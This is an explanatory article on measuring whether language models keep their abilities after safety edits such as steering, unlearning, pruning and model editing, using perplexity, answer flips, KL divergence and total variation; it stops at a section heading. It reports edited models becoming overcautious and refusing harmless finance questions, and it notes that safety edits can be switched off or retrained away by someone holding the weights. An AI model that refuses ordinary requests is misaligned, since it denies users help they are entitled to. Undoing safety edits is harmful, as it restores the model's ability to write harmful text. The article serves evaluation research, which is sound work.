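# Measuring whether a language model still works after a safety edit

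## What a safety edit changes and what should survive it

A safety edit changes a trained language model to make it behave more safely. The edit may make the model refuse requests for malware, or remove information about how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The same model also writes code, answers tax questions and summarises meetings, and those uses depend on many of the same internal numbers that the edit alters. Anyone who reports that an edit worked therefore has to show that the unwanted behaviour is gone and that everything else the model could do is intact. The second claim is much harder to check because nobody has a complete list of what the model could do before the edit.

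### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might have a probability of 0.92 and "located" 0.03, with tens of thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. A decoding procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens.

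The model turns text into probabilities through many layers of connected processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a weight as the strength of a connection between two units. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers that pass through the units while the model processes a particular text, so they differ for every prompt and every token. The activations at a given layer and token position form a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A direction in the space of these vectors often tracks something recognisable, such as how formal the text is.

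### Four kinds of edit

Steering changes activations and leaves the weights alone. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write the usual form as

h′ = h + α · n · v

where h is the activation vector at a chosen layer, v is a direction of length one, n scales the push to suit that layer, and α is a coefficient that sets how hard to push. To find v, they record activations on prompts that express a behaviour and on prompts that suppress it, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. A developer could steer towards refusal in this way to make a model turn down more dangerous requests. The software adds the vector at every token while the model runs, so switching the edit off is as easy as leaving out that step. It is just as easy for an attacker who holds the weights, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly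 treats intact weights as a limit on any claim that such a method has made a model unlearn something.

Unlearning is further training, and it changes the weights. Developers pick a forget set, the data whose influence should go, and a retain set, on which the model should stay as it was. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, give the general recipe as minimising a loss in two parts:

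L(forget) + λ · L(retain)

Training lowers the forget term by making the model worse on the forget set, or at least different there. The retain term grows when the model gets worse on the retain set, and λ sets the weight of that term. With λ at zero, nothing in the objective protects the rest of the model. A common safety use is removing hazardous biological knowledge, which researchers often test for with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. The methods differ mainly in the forget term. Gradient ascent raises the model's prediction error on the forget set, and Fan and colleagues note that it often pushes the model so far that it collapses. RMU pushes the model's activations on forget texts towards a random vector, and other methods train the model to answer that it doesn't know. In all of these methods, the retain set is only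 a sample of what the model should keep. If an ability with no examples in the retain set survives, it does so because it happens to resemble something that has examples there.

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole units or layers. Engineers mostly use it to make models smaller and faster, but Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used it for safety in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models, whose safeguards had been bypassed, and estimated how much less likely those answers would become if each weight were set to zero. They took the top-ranked weights, excluded any that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero. This changed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. Harmful answers fell sharply under every jailbreak they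 tried.

Model editing makes a small, targeted change to a model's weights. Researchers first used it to replace single facts, such as the name of a prime minister. *EVA* (2026) uses such edits to defend models against jailbreaks. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies a method called DINM, which finds where a model's internal representations of safe and unsafe inputs differ and changes the parameters there so that the model gives a safe answer.

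Unlearning, pruning and model editing can be reliably undone only by restoring a saved copy of the original model. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) classes both unlearning and knowledge editing as permanent, and the same is true of pruning that zeroes weights. But a permanent edit is not necessarily secure. When Orgad and colleagues trained their pruned models on harmful requests and answers, the models regained most of their ability to produce harmful text. They conclude that pruning had disrupted the means of producing the answers but left the underlying knowledge in place.

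### Target effect, collateral damage and edit strength

The target effect is the change the edit was meant to produce. Collateral damage is any loss the edit causes outside the target effect. Edit strength is set by α in steering, the share of weights zeroed in pruning, and the learning rate and number of steps in model editing. In unlearning, a smaller λ similarly strengthens the edit by giving the forget term more relative weight.

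Dong and colleagues show that measuring only the target effect of a safety edit can hide damage to the model. They applied DINM to several models, tested each on 50 attacks, and counted unsafe answers with an automatic classifier. Unsafe answers almost disappeared, but Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B now produced almost nothing except repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car.", which the classifier did not count as unsafe. Of the models they tested this way, only Qwen2-7B gave non-toxic answers without noticeable degeneration. On Mistral-7B, raising the learning rate or the number of steps generally reduced unsafe answers but increased repetition, so a developer who tuned edit strength on the safety score alone would have picked one of the most repetitive versions.

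Most damage is subtler than that, and it isn't always obvious whether a change is damage or an intended effect. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models lost most on instruction-following tests, and inspection showed that they had become too cautious, refusing more often even on harmless questions about personal finance. Those refusals are damage if the edit was meant to stop harmful answers, but some of them would count as success if it was meant to stop the model from giving financial advice. Developers can only tell the two apart if they write down the intended effect before they look at the results.

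Side effects are also far more common than damage. Ong and colleagues steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and had a second model score the outputs on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour caused statistically significant shifts in roughly 22 to 33 others. Many of these shifts are neither good nor bad. For example, a model that takes more initiative also tends to give longer explanations, which some users will like.

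### Capability scores and distance scores

Measures of collateral damage come in two broad types. A capability score measures how well a model does a task, such as the share of arithmetic problems it gets right. A distance score measures how far the edited model's outputs have moved from the original's, for better or worse.

A model's capability score can stay the same after an edit even if many of its answers change. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after an edit, but ten answers went from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. Counting changed answers gives a distance of at least 20 in 100, and a user who relied on one of the first ten is worse off. Distance can also misrepresent damage. An edited model that rephrases every answer will show a large distance with no loss of capability, while a single changed digit in a drug dose adds very little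 distance but could cause serious harm. The intended effect of the edit also adds distance, because a refusal is very different from the harmful answer it replaces, so a distance score meant to detect damage has to come from prompts outside the edit's target.

Both types depend on a fair comparison. The original and edited models need the same prompts, including any hidden instructions and worked examples, and the same decoding settings, length limit and grader. If the original runs with greedy decoding and the edited model with sampling, the gap between their scores reflects both the edit and the randomness of sampling. Even with identical settings, sampling leaves some noise, because the original model's answers vary from one run to the next. A control run measures this noise. When Ong and colleagues steered along random directions, judged scores moved by about 0.007 on a four-point scale,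 compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for the median significant side effect, so noise is unlikely to explain their result.

The software that runs a model can also affect its scores. In one experiment in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) switched to a faster program for running their models, and scores were consistently 2–3% worse than with their previous program. They say the switch caused part of the performance loss that had seemed to come from their edit in that experiment. People argue over losses of about this size when they decide whether an edit is safe to ship.

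### A worked case: capping the Assistant Axis

In January 2026, Lu and colleagues published a test of activation capping, a form of steering. They started from the idea that a chat model plays a character, the helpful Assistant, and can slip out of it. They had models play 275 other roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and recorded the activations. They then subtracted the average activation over the fully played roles from the default Assistant's average, and named the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Models whose activations lay far from the Assistant end were more likely to go along with harmful requests.

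Activation capping stops the model from drifting too far along that direction. At each chosen layer and every token, the software applies

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it, and τ is a threshold. If v has length one and τ is 5, an activation at position 7 gives min(2, 0) = 0 and stays unchanged. An activation at position 3 gives min(−2, 0) = −2, so the software adds 2v to bring it up to 5. Despite its name, the cap sets a minimum for how Assistant-like the activations may be, without changing anything at right angles to the axis. In its web post on the research, Anthropic presents capping as a gentler intervention than constant steering, which risks hurting capabilities.

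Lu and colleagues measured the target effect with 1,100 jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without any edit, these prompts succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The best capping settings on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, two models with public weights, reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% (Anthropic's post gives roughly 50%). This reduction is relative, so a 60% cut from baselines in that range would still leave 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working.

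The claim that capabilities survived rests on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Problems used |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | general knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8K | mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | emotional intelligence | 171 |

Lu and colleagues report no loss of performance at the chosen settings, and slight gains on some benchmarks at other settings. They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that the cap might weaken what they call soft skills. Their evaluation is more careful than those in many such studies, though they acknowledge that their set of benchmarks is limited.

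### What the four benchmarks could not have shown

Lu and colleagues chose their settings using the same four benchmarks on which they reported results. They tried four thresholds, three widths of layer band for each model and a range of depths, and looked for the best tradeoff between the total loss across the benchmarks and harmful responses. Settings chosen this way tend to score a little better on the benchmarks used to choose them than on new ones. A gain on one benchmark can also offset a loss on another in the total, although they plotted the four scores separately for the final settings.

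Sample size also limits how small a loss a test can detect. If a model passes 80% of 541 problems, the 95% margin of error on that score is about 3.4 percentage points. Running the original and edited models on the same problems reduces the uncertainty about the difference, but a real loss of a point or two could still go unnoticed.

A more serious gap is that the benchmarks mostly test the model on prompts where the cap does little. Lu and colleagues found that bounded tasks, technical questions and practical how-to requests keep a model near the Assistant end of the axis, while emotional disclosure, questions about the model's own nature and requests for a particular authorial voice pull it away. The correction equals the shortfall below the threshold, so it is largest on the second kind of prompt. Three of the four benchmarks consist of bounded tasks, and only EQ-Bench, with its 171 problems,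 comes close to testing the second kind. None of them scores a novelist's request for a bitter, unreliable narrator, which is the kind of voice the cap restrains. It is encouraging that the capped Qwen still took on a role while declining the harmful parts, but this was in a single replayed conversation.

Some losses would not show up in any of the four tests, however large the sample. The tests contain no long conversations and no borderline requests that a model ought to answer, so they could not reveal a model that loses track of a conversation after twenty turns or one that refuses too much. They count right answers but don't measure whether the model's confidence still matches how often it is right. Each gives only a total score for capability, so the edit could have made some right answers wrong and as many wrong answers right without changing the score. The *International AI Safety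 Report 2026* describes a general "evaluation gap", in which systems do well in controlled tests and worse in real use. For an edited model, the gap has an additional cause. The people who choose the tests usually choose the edit as well, and they can only test for damage they have thought of.

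## Perplexity on fixed text

The cheapest capability score for a language model measures how well it predicts text that people have already written. An evaluator feeds the edited model a passage and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The model writes nothing itself, so the test needs no sampling and no grader. Fixed-text perplexity turns those probabilities into one number:

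PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token.

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative natural logs are 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 1.386. Their average is 1.040, so the perplexity is exp(1.040), or about 2.83. The model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens has a perplexity of 50,000.

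Researchers often skip the exponential and report the average itself, which they call the loss and measure in nats per token. A rise of 0.1 nats multiplies perplexity by about 1.11, and a rise of one nat multiplies it by 2.72. Two unrelated models may cut the same text into different tokens, which makes their perplexities hard to compare. An edit normally leaves the tokenizer alone, so the original and edited models don't have this problem. (Generated-text perplexity, which a later section covers, swaps the roles and has a second model score what the edited model wrote.)

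### How an average hides narrow damage

If a model has a perplexity of 10.0 on a 1,000-token passage and an edit cuts the probability of ten tokens in it from 0.5 to 0.05, perplexity rises to about 10.23. Each of the ten tokens adds log 10, or about 2.30, to the total negative log-probability, which raises the average per token by 0.023.

For a user the change could be serious. A token with probability 0.5 is the model's top choice, barring an exact tie, and a token with probability 0.05 almost never is. If the ten tokens are names, dates or doses, the model now gets ten facts wrong that it used to get right. Perplexity would also reach 10.23 if every token in the passage became 2.3% less probable, but then hardly any answers would change. And if the other 990 tokens became about 2.4% more probable, perplexity would stay at 10.0 despite the ten lost facts.

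Ordinary prose makes this worse because most of its tokens are word endings, grammatical words and names that have already appeared. A model can predict those from context even when it has lost much of what it learned in training.

### Collapse is easy to see

Averages work much better when the damage is broad. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a single edit can wreck a model when made with ROME, a method that replaces one fact by changing a weight matrix in a single layer. After an edit meant to teach GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, the model wrote incoherent text and scored close to random guessing on three benchmarks.

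To learn how often this happens, they applied ROME to three models one fact at a time, restoring the original model before each edit. The facts came from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements. After each edit they measured perplexity on 50 sentences and counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. GPT-2-XL collapsed after 77 of the edits, GPT-J after 85 and Llama2-7b after 21. That is well under 1% of edits, and they suspect that earlier researchers missed the problem by testing only samples of edits or looking at averages. Running benchmarks after every edit would have been impractical, since even with 50 sentences the single-edit experiments took about 43 days on one GPU.

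The worst edit to GPT-2-XL produced a perplexity of 179,838. GPT-2-XL has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the edited model predicted English worse than it would have by giving every token the same probability.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether perplexity tracks ability. They made 23 damaged versions of each model, using whichever editing method produced the perplexity they needed. Twenty had perplexities spread as evenly as possible between the original model's value and 1,000, and the other three were near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. They tested every version on PIQA (physical common sense, two options), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending, four options) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). They also tested the Llama2 versions on part of MMLU (a multiple-choice exam), Natural Questions (factual questions) and SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension).

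They compared the two orderings with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on whether the versions with higher perplexity also have lower task scores. Every correlation was significant at p < 0.01, but with 23 versions a correlation of about 0.53 in size is enough to reach that level, so significance alone doesn't show that the orderings match closely. The correlations were lower for Natural Questions and SQuAD2.0 because scores on those two reached their minimum early, leaving few differences to rank.

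A separate experiment gives a better feel for the relationship. Here they took Llama2-7b and made 107 ordinary edits in a row with each of four methods:

| Version of Llama2-7b | Perplexity | PIQA | LAMBADA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.25 | 78.5% | 68.1% | 18.6% |
| ROME | 37.5 | 78.0% | 67.3% | 17.3% |
| MEMIT (edits several layers) | 99.8 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 1.2% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 2,170 | 57.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
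| MEND (a helper network proposes the changes) | 44,600 | 51.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random guessing | – | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Perplexity ranks the versions correctly. But the MEMIT version has lost almost all of its ability to answer factual questions, even though its perplexity is far below the collapse threshold of 1,000 and it still does reasonably well on PIQA.

Perplexity also exposed collapses that a standard test for side effects missed. That test, locality, checks whether an edited model still gives the same answers to unrelated questions. One edited GPT-2-XL had a perfect locality score even though its perplexity was above 6,000 and its PIQA accuracy was close to chance. Another had a locality score of zero even though its perplexity and PIQA score were intact.

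For safety edits, such an alarm is mainly useful for catching false success. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, pruned Llama-2 models and scored the toxicity of their output. When they pruned by removing the smallest weights, toxicity fell almost to zero at high pruning levels because the output was no longer language. Dong and colleagues' repetitive models passed a safety classifier in much the same way. A perplexity check takes very little compute and would probably flag both failures.

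Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity for spotting drastic changes in an edited model and say they don't intend it as a precise comparison of ability. People who cite the correlation without that limit claim more than the experiment supports.

### Pruned models that forgot facts

Engineers who prune models to save memory relied on perplexity to detect small differences between models. By 2023 several groups had reported that they could remove 50–60% of a model's weights with a negligible rise in perplexity. Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues tested that claim in *Compressing LLMs* (2023) using LLM-KICK, a collection of existing tasks chosen to show what pruned models can still do.

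They worked with Vicuna, a family of chat models from 2023, and pruned it without any retraining. One method removed the smallest weights, and two others, Wanda and SparseGPT, used sample text to estimate which weights mattered. A pruned model passed a task if its score stayed within 5% of the original's. The share of weights set to zero is the sparsity, and it could rise to very different levels before each measure showed a problem:

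| Measure | Sparsity at which it still held up |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | about 45–60% |
| Factual questions, from memory | 20–25% |
| MMLU | about 20–40% |
| Open-ended chat questions, graded by GPT-4 | about 25% |
| Trivia questions, with relevant documents supplied | about 40% (7B model), 50% (13B model) |

Every pruning method had failed on questions that required recalling facts by the time sparsity reached 30–35%, and scores dropped steeply beyond that. Pruning in the regular patterns that speed up some chips, such as removing two weights in every four, cut the factual score by at least half. MMLU scores fell less steeply, which Jaiswal and colleagues attributed to the multiple-choice format, because picking the right option is easier than producing the answer. The pruned models' wrong answers were still fluent and coherent.

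The last row suggests why perplexity stayed flat. Heavily pruned models could still find the answer when the relevant documents were in the prompt, and they also summarised news stories well. They had lost much of what they had memorised but could still use the text they were given, which is mostly what predicting the next word of an article requires.

A safety edit can also lose facts while average perplexity stays the same, and an edit that removes knowledge on purpose seems at least as likely as pruning to do this. The sparsity levels above don't apply to safety edits, though. Orgad and colleagues, for instance, zeroed a far smaller and more targeted set of weights.

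### Two ranges of damage

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they cover different amounts of damage. The correlation experiment's twenty perplexity levels between 37 and 1,000 are roughly 50 apart, so its mildest damaged Llama2 probably had more than twice the original's perplexity. Everything Jaiswal and colleagues describe happens at lower perplexities than that. A rank correlation can be strong over a range from 37 to 50,000 even if there is no useful relationship between 37 and 40.

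A well-made safety edit should fall in that narrow lower range. Developers rarely release a model that has visibly collapsed, so the doubtful cases are mostly ones where perplexity has risen by a few percent. A small rise can hide errors on related facts. In *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 factual edits at once, used the same 50 sentences to check for collapse, and tested neighbouring facts, such as who makes the iPhone after an edit about who makes the iPad. With MEMIT, GPT-J's perplexity rose only from 39.8 to 42.2, but its accuracy on neighbouring facts was 69%. Llama-2's perplexity rose from 30.6 to 42.1, still far from a collapse, but its accuracy on neighbouring facts was 29%. With PMET, a more precise method, Llama-2's perplexity barely changed, but its accuracy on neighbouring facts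 was only 76%.

Small rises in perplexity carry some information if the evaluator tests them properly. Xu and colleagues compared the pruned and original versions of a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 with a paired test, which uses the difference on each piece of text. Perplexity was significantly higher from 30% pruning onwards with all four pruning methods. Factual answers failed at about the same level of pruning in Vicuna, although the models differ, so a rise that looked negligible on a chart may already have been a sign of damage. The rise alone doesn't show whether there is a little damage everywhere or a lot in one place.

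Perplexity can also exaggerate a loss. In a sequential-editing study that a later section describes, it tripled while MMLU scores stayed put.

### The 2026 evidence on loss and accuracy

*Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed study so far of how fixed-text loss changes when engineers shrink a model. Its goal was to predict the damage before compression. It covers pruning, quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) and distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers).

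Their loss uses the same formula as before but is computed on better-chosen tokens. They give the model a question and score only the tokens of a reference answer, so the result doesn't depend on how well the model predicts general prose. They do this separately for mathematics, code and questions that require combining several facts, with 64 problems each.

They then fitted a curve to predict actual performance from loss across seven pruned models. One S-shaped curve fit the results for mathematics, code and two trivia measures, and they found no sign that different model families needed different curves. On such a curve, accuracy changes little while loss is low, drops steeply in the middle, and flattens out near zero. This supports, on much newer models, the broad claim of Yang and colleagues that ability falls when loss rises a lot.

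The curve was poor at predicting the accuracy of a single model. Cheng and colleagues fitted it on three pruned models and used the measured loss of a fourth to predict its accuracy, repeating this for four models at three levels of pruning. The predictions were off by 14.7 percentage points on average. A simpler rule that used only the original model's accuracy and the share of weights kept, not loss, was off by 14.5. This comparison is slightly unfair to loss, since the curve didn't use the original accuracy. The researchers attribute much of the error to measuring accuracy on only 64 problems, but sampling noise at that size is usually around five points or less, so it can't explain all of it. Errors this large make the curve useless for judging whether an edit lowered accuracy by two points.

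In some more troubling results, loss improved but the answers didn't. Four pruned versions of OLMo-3-32B had lower question-answering loss than the original, but their share of exactly correct answers did not rise. On 384 fresh questions, a quantized Gemma 3 4B had a loss of 5.90 nats, against 6.20 for the original, which makes its perplexity about 26% lower. Yet it gave exactly correct answers to only 8.6% of the questions, compared with 27.6% for the original. With a longer output limit and a more forgiving way of extracting the answer, the figures were 8.1% and 23.4%, so cut-off answers don't fully explain the gap.

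Loss on reference answers can improve while accuracy falls. Suppose the reference answer to one question starts with a token that the original model gives a probability of 0.001, because it would have answered differently. The edited model gives that token 0.01, which lowers the loss on it by 2.3 nats, but the model still answers wrongly. On a second question, the edit lowers the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 0.3, and another token overtakes it at 0.35. Loss on the right token rises by only 0.5 nats, but the model now answers this question wrongly too. Over the two questions, total loss has fallen by 1.8 nats and accuracy has dropped from one in two to zero.

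Perplexity on fixed text also can't show whether a model will stop when its answer is complete. Cheng and colleagues distilled a small Gemma model from answers with no end marker, and it kept generating until it hit the length limit on 99% of questions. They then retrained it with a marker at the end of every answer. Its loss on the reference answers hardly changed (5.458 before, 5.465 after), but it now stopped every time, and exact matches under a 32-token limit rose from zero to 12%.

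### Which text to use

Evaluators who report a single perplexity usually compute it on WikiText-2, which consists entirely of Wikipedia articles. Another text can give another verdict on the same change to the same model. The table below converts some of the losses that Cheng and colleagues measured into perplexity relative to the original model, where 1.00 means no change:

| Model and change | Mathematics | Code | Multi-step questions |
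|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, 30% of weights pruned | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 30% pruned | 2.29 | 4.35 | 1.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B, 30% pruned | 1.97 | 2.16 | 18.0 |
| Muse 30B, quantized to 4 bits | 4.85 | 7.85 | 0.90 |

The quantized Muse appears slightly improved when tested on the multi-step questions but severely damaged when tested on code. No kind of text is always the most sensitive. Among the pruned models, code shows the most damage in Gemma 3 4B, while the multi-step questions show by far the most in Gemma 4 31B. An evaluator therefore has to measure perplexity on several kinds of text and report the results separately, because pooling them would bring back the averaging problem.

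The 50-sentence set that Yang and colleagues built is broader than Wikipedia but still limited. Half its sentences come from web pages linked on Reddit and another quarter from a general web crawl, with a few from Wikipedia, news and books. All are in English, so a model that could no longer handle French or Python might still pass. The sentences are also isolated and short, averaging about 23 words in the full collection, which gives a model little context. This probably helps explain why Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of about 37 on these sentences and 5.47 on WikiText-2. A threshold such as 1,000 therefore applies only to the text it was set on.

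Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on books, web pages, Reddit, Stack Overflow and scientific papers as well as the usual Wikipedia text, and also compared dialects. The original Llama-2-13B predicted African American English worse than standard English, both in tweets and in books. Pruning raised perplexity on both dialects and didn't close the gap. Even with half its weights removed, the model predicted standard English better than the intact model predicted African American English. If perplexity on copyedited prose is still low after an edit, a developer still knows little about how well the model works for people who write differently.

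Conversation matters most for safety edits, but general text corpora contain little that resembles a user asking an assistant for help. Wikipedia, for example, contains no requests, so a model that has started refusing harmless medical questions could have the same perplexity on it as before the edit. Evaluators can address this by measuring perplexity on good existing answers to harmless requests, in the model's own chat format. They should keep these answers separate from any text used to tune the edit, as a later section discusses.

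Even perplexity on helpful answers can miss new refusals, because the fixed text continues past the point where the model would have refused. Suppose a helpful answer has 300 tokens, and the edit cuts the probability of its first token from 0.9 to 0.05 because the model is now more likely to open with an apology. If the model still predicts the other 299 tokens as well as before, perplexity on the answer rises by only about 1%. An evaluator can detect this change by reporting the loss on the first few tokens of each answer separately.

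## Distance from the original model

An edit can change many of a model's answers without changing its accuracy. If 60 answers on a 1,000-question exam go from right to wrong and 60 go from wrong to right, 12% of the outcomes change, but a significance test on accuracy would show no difference. A distance score compares the original and edited models question by question or token by token, so gains can't cancel losses.

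### Right answers lost and gained

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) made this argument for compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They called a change from a right answer to a wrong one, or from wrong to right, a flip, and didn't count switches between two wrong options. Counting those switches on multiple-choice tests would have raised their figures by another 20–40%.

They mostly tested Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion parameters and compressed each with up to six quantization schemes. Some of their results on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, were:

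| Model and scheme | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70b, GPTQ, 8-bit weights | 63.2% | −0.01 | 0.3% |
| Yi-34b, bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 74.9% | +0.05 | 2.5% |
| Llama2-13b, GPTQ, 4-bit weights | 53.5% | −0.14 | 6.5% |
| Llama2-70b, bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 63.2% | −0.78 | 5.7% |
| Llama2-7b, SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 47.2% | −2.36 | 13.6% |

Pruning gave the same picture. As Dutta and colleagues removed more of Llama2-13b's weights with Wanda, accuracy barely moved while flips rose steadily.

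Gains and losses nearly balance because the model was less sure of its wrong answers beforehand, so more of them changed. This offsets the fact that, on a question with four options, a right answer has three ways to become wrong while a wrong answer has only one way to become right. The gap between the probabilities of Llama2-70b's best and second-best options averaged 0.76 on the questions it got right and 0.43 on those it got wrong, and small gaps are easier to overturn. With 4-bit bitsandbytes, 5.0% of its right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones. About half of the changed wrong answers became right, which is more than chance would predict. Per 100 questions, the model lost about 3.2 right answers and gained about 2.4.

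Some of those gains are probably luck. In *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) removed layers from Llama2-7B and tested it on 3,498 reading-comprehension questions. The pruned model lost 305 right answers and gained 353, so accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points. The original model had been less certain about the questions that flipped between right and wrong, and the researchers suspect that the pruned model guessed many of its new right answers. They proposed a score called stability, which measures the share of outcomes that didn't flip and gives more weight to questions on which the original was confident. Gains don't always offset losses; on a test of Chinese idioms, the pruned model lost 563 right answers and gained only 177.

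It is harder to establish whether users would notice the flips. Dutta and colleagues ran their models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, with GPT-4 as the grader. Llama2-70b scored 7.43 out of ten before compression and 7.02 with 4-bit bitsandbytes. The transcripts showed that the 4-bit model often ignored instructions. When it was asked to list only books published after 1980, its list went back to 1954. In the larger models, more flips on MMLU generally went with lower MT-Bench scores, but the grading was noisy. The 8-bit copy of Llama2-70b scored 0.2 lower than the original despite flipping only 0.3% of its MMLU answers, and a 4-bit Llama2-13b with 8% flips scored 0.3 higher than its original. The 4-bit Llama2-70b's drop of 0.4 is not much larger than these differences, so the transcripts are better evidence than the scores. Dutta and colleagues describe flips as a warning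 that may or may not be followed by visible damage.

### Measuring distance in probabilities

Flips of this kind need questions with known answers, and they leave out changes in probability that don't reverse an answer. Two other distance scores use the probabilities directly and work on any text:

KL = (1/T) · Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) · log(pₜ(v) / qₜ(v))

TV = (1/T) · Σₜ ½ · Σᵥ |pₜ(v) − qₜ(v)|

The original model gives token v the probability pₜ(v) at position t, and the edited model gives it qₜ(v). Both models receive the same preceding tokens at each of the T positions. KL divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. Total variation (TV) runs from 0 to 1. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) explain TV in *Accuracy is Not Enough* as the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

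Perplexity uses only the probability of the actual next token, while these scores use the probabilities of every possible next token. Neither score can be negative at any position, so changes at different positions can't cancel out.

The two scores can disagree about which change is larger. Suppose there are only two possible tokens:

| Original probabilities | Edited probabilities | Total variation | KL (nats) | Top token |
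|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.020 | changes |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.051 | stays the same |

Total variation is the same in both rows because each change moves a tenth of the probability. KL is two and a half times as large in the lower row because it depends on ratios, and one token there becomes three times as likely. Under greedy decoding, though, only the change in the upper row, which has the smaller KL, alters the text the model generates.

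KL also depends on which model comes first in the formula. Swapping the two models in the lower row raises KL from 0.051 to 0.070. Researchers don't all use the same order. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026), which tests small interventions on a model's internal activity, puts the unchanged model first in its main measure and the changed one first in one of its diagnostics. A KL figure means little unless the report states the order, the text used and whether the logarithms are natural.

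### From distance to changed tokens

Dutta and colleagues found that KL and flips rank compressed models almost identically on MMLU, with a Spearman correlation of 0.981. But a developer can't use that correlation to work out how many tokens will change at a given KL, such as 0.05 nats. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) studied how KL converts to flips, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of alteration included quantization, several pruning methods, removal of whole layers and random noise added to the weights. Felicio ran each copy on the same text as its original, usually an answer the original had generated. Felicio counted a flip wherever the top-ranked token differed, so these flips need no answer key.

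The flip rate was close to the total variation. The median ratio between them was 1.05, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. If total variation is 0.03, roughly 3% of the top-ranked tokens have changed.

The number of flips grows roughly with the square root of KL, so a method that cuts KL to a quarter only halves the number of flips. This is because when a change shifts a model's internal scores for the tokens twice as far, the gap between the top two tokens also moves twice as far, but KL roughly quadruples. Felicio saw this in Gemma models that Google had trained to tolerate 4-bit storage. These models had 43–71% lower KL than ordinary 4-bit copies, but only 23–45% fewer flips.

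Two texts with the same average KL can also have different numbers of flips, depending on how the change is spread across tokens. Suppose two texts of 100 tokens each have an average KL of 0.01 nats. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.01, so the square root at each token is 0.1. In the second, ten tokens have a KL of 0.1 and the rest have none, so the square roots average only 0.032. The second text would have about a third as many flips. GSM8K, the set of mathematics problems, is close to the second case because most tokens in a worked solution are nearly certain. Ordinary prose spreads the change more evenly. For a single model, the ratio of flips to the square root of KL varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 between texts, and across all models and texts it varied fourfold. Total variation avoids this problem because it needs no square root.

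Felicio then checked how often each score would mislead someone comparing two compressed models. The table gives the share of pairs in which the copy with the smaller distance had more flips, counting only pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%:

| Pairs compared | KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

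KL is a sound way to rank edits of the same model when it is measured on the same text. Across reports, ranking by KL still puts about nine pairs in ten in the right order, which is enough for a rough impression but risky for a close decision.

### Where the predictions failed

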